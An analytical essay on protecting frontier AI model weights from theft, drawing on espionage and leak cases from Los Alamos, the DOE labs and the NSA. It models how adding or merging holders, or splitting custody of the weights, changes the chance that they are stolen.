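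The Shadow Brokers case is the best evidence of how quickly other people can use a stolen digital weapon. In April 2017 the group published EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into computers that run Microsoft Windows. Four weeks later, someone used it to spread WannaCry, which locked people's files, demanded a ransom and disrupted hospitals across England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, EternalBlue helped spread NotPetya, which wiped computers around the world. The same governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House later put the damage at $10 billion. Other people can also improve a stolen tool. De Tomas Colatin notes in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* that someone modified EXTRABACON, another of the stolen tools, to work on newer versions of Cisco's software than the NSA's version did.

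Theft of weights would be worse than theft of hacking tools in one respect, because a model that is good at finding flaws will keep finding new ones after people fix the old ones. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the tool became public, and some people suspected that the NSA had tipped the company off, according to *The Shadow Brokers* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Anyone who installed the fix was safe from that tool. The tools were more dangerous in another respect, since a criminal gang could run EternalBlue on any cheap computer, without the chips that a frontier model needs.

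### What the atomic spies passed on

At least three people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union during the Second World War:

- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team in 1944, worked on the theory of implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. In June 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the bomb, with its main dimensions.
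- Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was 19 when he approached Soviet intelligence in 1944. He also described implosion.
- David Greenglass, an army machinist, made parts for experiments on the explosives. He passed on rough sketches, which were much less useful to a physicist but helped to confirm what the Soviets had from elsewhere.

In 2019, more than 70 years after the espionage, the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, an army technician named Oscar Seborer. Other spies worked at different Manhattan Project sites.

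AI Frontiers writes that the FBI ran rigorous background checks on everyone who worked on the Manhattan Project. That can't be true of Klaus Fuchs, because the Americans admitted him on Britain's assurance, and British officials had cleared him despite an old report that he was a communist. The same problem would arise at an international lab, or at a national lab with visitors from allied countries, because each government would depend on the others' vetting.

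Better vetting might have caught Fuchs, but it would have had a harder time with Hall, who was barely an adult and had little past to investigate. Hall volunteered to spy for the Soviets, apparently because he feared what an American monopoly on the bomb would lead to. A safety lab should worry about this motive more than most government bodies do. It would hire people who think hard about how dangerous AI could be in the wrong hands, and some of them may come to think that their own government can't be trusted with it. Investigators are good at finding debt and foreign relatives, but these would not reveal such a person.

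Open discussion within the laboratory made the spies more useful. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each scientist to know only what their own task required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him to let the scientists there talk much more freely, including at a regular colloquium, because the bomb's problems cut across specialities. This probably sped up work on the bomb, but it also meant that a physicist like Fuchs could describe far more than his own calculations.

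Historians disagree about how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress put the gain at 18 months or more. The historian David Holloway, in his study of Stalin's bomb, reported that without espionage the Soviets could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than they did. Others, including Alex Wellerstein, have suggested a smaller effect. Soviet scientists repeated much of the work to check it, partly because the programme's chief, Lavrenti Beria, didn't trust the spies. The slowest step may also have been finding and processing enough uranium, which stolen documents couldn't supply.

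These estimates are a poor guide to what a thief would gain from weights. The Soviets had to build reactors and factories before they could use the bomb design, whereas stealing weights is closer to stealing a finished bomb that the thief can copy. The atomic case is a better guide to the theft of research ideas, which save a rival some mistakes, though it still has to build the model itself. However, if models keep improving at their present rate, a year or two would be a much bigger gain in AI than it was in the 1940s.

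The laboratory's own security also did little to uncover the spies. American codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949 from Soviet messages sent during the war, and he confessed early in 1950, more than four years after handing over the bomb's design. The same messages exposed Hall, but using them in court would have revealed that the United States could read them, and prosecutors never charged him.

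### Science and security at the weapons laboratories

For decades, Los Alamos and the Energy Department's other weapons laboratories have had to combine open-minded science with strict secrecy, as a state safety lab would. In March 1999, after allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs, President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to review their security. The board (1999) concluded that the department represented the best of American science but had "the worst security record on secrecy" its panel had ever encountered.

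The panel found that the laboratories had developed some of the most advanced physical security technology in the world, but were weak at vetting staff, protecting information and catching spies. According to Nextgov's *Report berates DOE lab security* (1999), officials were still telling the panel about holes in the computer networks a few weeks before it published its report. A visitor who saw the fence and guards at a new AI lab could easily conclude that the whole site was secure, even if it had the same weaknesses.

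The board blamed the managers more than the technology. Reviews over 25 years had found the same problems, and officials had dealt with reform by waiting it out, which was easy in a department that had nine secretaries in 22 years. Reforms drawn up by a task force in 1990 almost disappeared after the next administration took office, and the deputy secretary's 1996 list lapsed when he left. The department's officials even resisted a presidential directive on security in 1998. Reforms at a state safety lab could lapse in the same way each time a minister or a government changed. A company's chief executive may well stay longer than a minister, but might also be the one who doesn't want to pay for security.

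It was less clear how much the laboratories had lost. American intelligence agencies judged that China had obtained secret weapons information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its weapons programme. The board broadly agreed, but found that the evidence about particular laboratories and channels fell short of proof. It thought that both the alarming and the reassuring claims had gone too far. The board also defended the laboratories' foreign scientists, some of whom had made almost irreplaceable contributions.

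The investigation of one suspect, Wen Ho Lee, shows how badly a hunt for spies can go. Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, had copied nuclear weapons codes from a secure network to an open one and then to portable tapes, a serious breach of the rules. The government held him in solitary confinement for nine months but never proved he had given China anything. He pleaded guilty to a single count, and the judge apologised to him. A lab that needs Chinese-born researchers would lose some of them after one case like this, and the remaining staff might hesitate to report a colleague.

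Reform at the laboratories was slow even after 1999, although Congress created a new agency inside the Energy Department to run them. In 2004 Los Alamos stopped most of its work, in some areas for months, to search for secret computer disks that turned out never to have existed. In 2006 police answering a drug call found classified Los Alamos documents, some on a portable drive, in the home of a former contract worker.

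### What the NSA changed after Snowden

Agencies may still learn from their disasters, and the NSA is the best place to test this. Between August 2012 and May 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million sensitive documents from its systems, by the count of the Department of Defense Inspector General, who audits the agency. Snowden gave many of them to journalists. From June 2013 the NSA drew up 40 measures to prevent another such theft. These included reducing the number of administrators, requiring two people to be present in data centres, making users with privileged access prove their identity in two ways, and monitoring those users with software. Anne Neuberger also described independent audits to AI Frontiers.

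The NSA's director wanted all 40 security initiatives finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. In the first half of 2016, the inspector general checked seven that mattered most for controlling insiders and found that the NSA had carried out two effectively, two in part and three ineffectively. Auditors found unlocked server racks in Texas, in Utah and at a research laboratory on a university campus in North Carolina.

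One failed measure was meant to reduce the number of "data transfer agents", the people allowed to move files on and off the networks with removable media. Before the reforms, the NSA didn't know how many it had, because it kept the list by hand and the file had become corrupted. In early 2014 it made them all reapply, declared that the number of requests was lower than its old guess, and marked the job as complete. The number of agents then rose for the next year. An AI lab could make the same mistake by announcing a cut in the number of people who can copy its weights without first counting how many already can.

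The NSA replied that it was proud of what it had achieved in a short time on a huge network, and that no measure could remove the risk entirely. The inspector general accepted that the agency had reduced some of the risk. A lab would have an easier job because it could begin with one building and a short list of people with access, while the NSA had to add controls to a vast system during worldwide operations.

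Later inspections found both progress and continuing gaps. In a report covering the six months to March 2022, the NSA Office of the Inspector General found consistent practice in six of eight areas of computer security, compared with one the year before. It also found that data centres were still not properly applying the two-person rule, almost nine years after Snowden's leaks. Eleven systems appeared not to be sending records to the central system that audits their use. One had sent nothing for about 18 months, and about six months of its records no longer existed, so a thief who worked on that system during those six months would have left little evidence.

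Agencies also learn poorly from each other. Schulte stole from the CIA three years after Snowden stole from the NSA, using the kind of administrator powers that the NSA was trying to restrict. The CIA's task force admitted that the agency had been too slow to adopt safeguards it knew were necessary after breaches at other agencies. A new lab would therefore need staff who had worked on these reforms.

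### Leaks since the reforms

The monitoring has caught some leakers quickly. In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, printed a secret report on Russian hacking and mailed it to a news website. When the website asked the government about the document, the NSA found that six people had printed it and that one of them, Winner, had contacted the website from her work computer. The FBI arrested her within days. But the search began only because journalists sent the government a copy of the document, which no foreign intelligence service would do.

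Jareh Dalke worked at the NSA for less than a month in 2022 and left with secret documents. He tried to sell them to Russia, but the buyer was an undercover FBI agent. Counter-intelligence caught him after he had taken the documents out of the building, which would be too late for model weights if he had found a real buyer first. In 2023 investigators traced a large leak of military secrets on the chat service Discord to Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Air National Guard. Superiors had caught Teixeira looking at intelligence he didn't need and told him to stop, but they left his access in place, whereas the CIA had tried to revoke Schulte's.

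Two-person approval would do more than any other control to prevent thefts like these, but it depends heavily on how carefully the second person checks requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 people have access to the weights and each has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding to steal them in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is about 3%. If every copy needs a colleague's approval, and colleagues approve one request in ten without looking, the chance of a successful theft falls to about 0.3%. If they approve half without looking, it falls only to 1.5%. People who work side by side tend to trust each other, as Linwei Ding's colleague at Google did when asked to scan a badge. A lab could choose approvers from another department and occasionally submit a fake request to see whether anyone objects.

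Insiders also steal from companies that do secret work. In February 2026 a court sentenced Peter Williams, a former executive at the defence contractor L3Harris, to more than seven years in prison. CyberScoop reported that he had sold at least eight hacking tools, or parts of them, to a Russian broker for millions of dollars. The tools were meant only for the American government and its allies. According to Lawfare, the broker says it resells to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. Williams had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, so he was the kind of person an AI company or a state lab would hire to keep spies out.

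## How one more holder changes the chance of theft

A government could set up a state safety lab to replace the companies' frontier projects or to work alongside them. If three companies hold frontier weights, the first plan cuts the number of holders to one and the second raises it to four.

The two plans are easy to confuse because both involve a government lab with strong security. The argument that one site is easier to guard than three supports a monopoly like the one Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, not a lab that opens while OpenAI and Anthropic carry on as before. The number of holders matters because a foreign service may need only one successful theft. Even a perfectly guarded lab can't keep a capability from a rival if a company loses an equally good model.

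### One project instead of several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine replacement in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), a research note on whether the United States should have a single project to build AGI (AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do). They define centralising as either merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one.

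They think a single project's weights would be harder to steal, all else being equal, for two reasons. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more resources, including the government's strongest protection, than any of the projects it replaced.

But a single project might provoke more serious attacks, and sooner, leaving it less time to build its defences. It might also be large enough to give spies more ways in. Some weak points, such as separate security systems, increase with the number of projects, while others, such as staff and buildings, increase with total size. In a later discussion, Forethought gave the example of three labs with 100 employees each. If the government replaces them with a 1,000-person project to beat China, spies have fewer networks to break into but more than three times as many people to recruit.

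The separate projects could also become more secure without merging. The government could provide strong security or require it. Companies might accept the burden because AGI would be so profitable, although officials might find it hard to check whether they comply. Research could also make strong security cheaper for everyone. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that foreign services would be more motivated to steal them, and that it isn't clear which effect is larger.

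They expect centralising to do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. Suppose, with invented figures, that better defences add 20 units to the cost of a theft. A criminal group that expected to gain 10 units would give up, but a Chinese intelligence service that expected to gain 100 would still expect to gain 80. China is among the most capable attackers, and it would have more to gain than others because it is competing with the United States to build AGI. Centralising could increase that gain if pooling American resources made China less likely to win without stealing. The case for a single project is therefore weakest against attackers like China, which a state lab would worry about most.

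### Replies from the critics

Readers challenged this argument in the comments on a forum copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project*. One objected that Hadshar and Davidson seemed to compare projects at the same date, by which time the merged project would have a better model and so attract more spies. If the models were equally capable, this reader argued, spies would want the weights just as much in either case and the merged project would guard them better, so merging should reduce theft.

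Forethought told a reader that a government decision to pool everything would convince China that AGI was crucial and that the United States wanted to dominate, so China would try harder to steal the same model. The reader found this plausible but thought the effect might differ if the government aimed to make AI safe. Forethought agreed, though it considered that aim much less likely than beating China. This worry therefore applies less to a state safety lab, if rivals believe the lab's stated aim.

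Another reader doubted that earlier attacks would do much harm, because the thieves would get weaker models. Forethought replied that it was not confident strong security would be in place before models became dangerous, whether or not the government centralised.

Other critics focused on the worst-defended company. Companies differ in how much they care about security, and a thief can target the most careless one, whereas a government project would probably care at least as much as the average company. One critic illustrated the risk with made-up numbers. If a single project has a 50% chance of losing its weights, three separate projects might each have a 33% chance, because attackers would have to divide their effort and be less interested in each model. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.67^3, or about 70%. Another critic added that more projects mean more people who could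 talk or turn out to be spies.

Forethought responded that several projects don't have to be as secure as a single one, only secure enough for the risks involved. It expected that the American government could provide SL4, and maybe SL5, for two to five projects. The government may well be able to do that, but OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly still at or just below SL3 in December 2026, so the critics have the stronger case until the government acts.

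### Adding up the risks

A simple model illustrates the difference between the two plans. Suppose each holder has a fixed chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, these risks are independent, and all the AI models are equally good. The chance of at least one theft is then one minus the chance that no weights are stolen. The risks below are invented.

| Holders | Calculation | Chance of at least one theft |
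|---|---|---|
| Three companies at 20% each | 1 − 0.8^3 | 48.8% |
| The same companies and a state lab at 5% | 1 − 0.8^3 × 0.95 | 51.4% |
| Companies at 18% each and a state lab at 5% | 1 − 0.82^3 × 0.95 | 47.6% |
| Companies at 18% each, no state lab | 1 − 0.82^3 | 44.9% |
| One project at 5% | 0.05 | 5% |

Adding the lab raises the total chance of theft by about 2.6 percentage points, which is the chance that the lab loses its weights in a year when no company does. The total rises even though the lab's own risk is only a quarter of a company's. Any extra holder raises it unless that holder's risk is zero or it makes the others safer.

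The lab could offset its own risk by improving the companies' security. For instance, it might be the first to use chips that hide the weights from the host computer, and tell the companies about any faults it found in the chips. Each company's risk would need to fall only from 20% to about 18.6% to offset the lab's, and at 18% the total would be lower than it was without the lab. But if the government could do the same security research at an institute without frontier weights, the total would fall further, to 44.9%. So unless the research requires a real frontier model to defend, the companies' improvement is not a reason to give the lab weights. The lab could also make the companies less safe by hiring away their security staff. If that raised each company's risk to 21%, the total would be about 53%.

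In this model, replacing the three companies with a single project is much safer than adding a fourth holder. The project is worse than the three companies only if its risk exceeds 48.8%, more than twice that of a single company. If the government first hardened the companies so that each had a 5% risk, their combined risk, and therefore the threshold, would fall to 14.3%.

### What the simple model leaves out

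The holders' risks are linked because they buy many of the same chips and programs. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a thief uses a shared flaw to steal all three companies' weights, and that separate weaknesses bring each company's total risk to 20%, as before. Compared with the case where the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft falls from 48.8% to about 37%, but the chance that all three lose their weights rises from 0.8% to about 10%. A state lab with the same flaw would add less to the chance of at least one theft than it does in the table, because a thief who used the flaw would already have the companies' weights.

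One holder's weak security can also directly endanger the others. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk published on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how China stole plans for an American fighter jet. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies working on the jet and used that access to reach others. If a state lab exchanged software and models with AI companies, a spy who broke into either side could use those links to reach the other.

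Attackers also move between targets. A service that wants only one good model will probably target the weakest holder, so adding a well-guarded lab may hardly change its chance of getting one. Closing the companies leaves the project as the only target. If the project then faces four times as many attempts, each with the same chance of success as before, its risk rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%. Matching the companies' 48.8% risk would take about thirteen times the original number of attempts.

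The probability model also treats every theft as equally bad. An outdated state model would add little to what a foreign service could steal, but a merged project's model could be much more valuable than any one company's because the project would pool the companies' computing power. Suppose the merged model is worth 300 units to a thief and each company's model is worth 100, with no extra value in stealing a second. At a risk of 18.5%, the expected loss from the merged project is 55.5 units, compared with 48.8 from the three companies. In this case, merging increases the expected loss even though it makes a theft much less likely.

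If the comparison is at the same level of capability, as the first critic wanted, the merged project's file is also worth 100 units and the expected loss is only 18.5 units. But a merged project might reach that capability sooner, when its defences are less ready.

### Splitting the weights between holders

Extra holders can make theft harder if each has only part of what a thief needs, an arrangement called split custody. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes it for a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

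Under this plan, the project would replace other frontier developers, since members would ban frontier training outside it. Forethought proposes splitting the weights mainly to stop the United States, which would have half the computing power on its territory, from taking the model for itself. Splitting them would also hinder a foreign spy.

Forethought's newsletter article *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which could protect the key that decrypts the weights. In the simplest case, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the first holder gets the point at height 10, the second gets 13 and the third gets 16. Any two holders can draw the line and find the 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height.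 Real versions use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. To require six founders out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

If a thief needs two parts and has an independent 10% chance of getting each in a year, the chance of getting both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the thief needs six parts out of nine, the chance is about one in 16,000. But if nine countries each kept a complete copy with the same 10% risk, the chance of at least one theft would be 61%.

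These figures depend on the breaches being independent. If a shared weakness, such as the same vetting database or the same supplier, accounts for 5 percentage points of each holder's 10% risk, the chance of losing both parts rises from 1% to about 5%. A thief can also collect the parts in different years. If the breaches are independent, the chance of getting both parts over five years is about 17%. The holders can prevent this by regularly replacing all the parts with new ones that don't work with the old, and destroying the old ones.

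Split custody also makes it easier to lose access to the model. If four of the nine founders refuse to cooperate, or lose their parts to sabotage, the other five can't decrypt the weights. Forethought also acknowledges that involving more countries could make security harder. Its plan is meant to reduce the motive for theft by offering outside countries a share of the profits and access to the project's models, as long as they don't attack members or train frontier models without permission. A smaller country might well accept, but China might prefer having its own copy over relying on access that its rivals could withdraw.

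### Running a model that nobody holds whole

Split custody protects the weights less when the holders assemble them to run the model. The data centre then has a complete copy, which a thief can take without stealing the separate parts. If the site has a 10% chance of a breach over a year of continuous use, splitting the stored copy can't bring the total risk of theft below 10%. If the site holds the assembled weights for only one month of the year, its risk is about 0.9%, and the total, including 1% for the stored parts, is about 1.9%. Split custody therefore suits a safety lab's old and altered versions, which it needs only occasionally, better than the model its researchers use every day.

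Researchers have looked for ways to run a model without assembling it in one place. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists several, including model splitting, in which each party runs only its own part of the model. A thief with one part could try to restore the rest by training. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) measured how much training this takes for models that recognise images or play games. The difficulty depended less on the number of missing weights than on their type and location, so a thief with the right part might need little training. Martic and colleagues thought the method might work in some cases where training is very expensive, as it is for frontier models.

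*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a version in which the parts keep changing. Parts in use at the same moment work together exactly like the original model, but parts stolen at different times don't fit together. The method was designed for groups that train a model together without trusting each other. It assumes that an attacker has far less computing power than the project, which is reasonable for a dishonest participant but risky for a large state.

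Another method, secure multi-party computation, lets the parties calculate with scrambled shares of the weights, so no machine holds them in readable form. It is still far too slow for frontier models. In one set of tests on small models in *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to four raised the time per run from about 0.5 to 1.8 seconds, not counting delays from sending data between sites. A faster two-party system, *FuseFSS* (2026), took about three seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-large, a 2018 language model with roughly 1/8,000 as many weights as Kimi K3.

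A state body that only wants to test a model may not need to hold its weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. They tested a model on a set of biology questions inside a secure enclave, a form of confidential computing that hid the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic. The test took less than two hours. The model, GPT-2, and the questions were already public, so neither side risked a real secret. Using the method on the largest models will take more work, and asking a model questions is much simpler than the research for which a state safety lab would most need weights.
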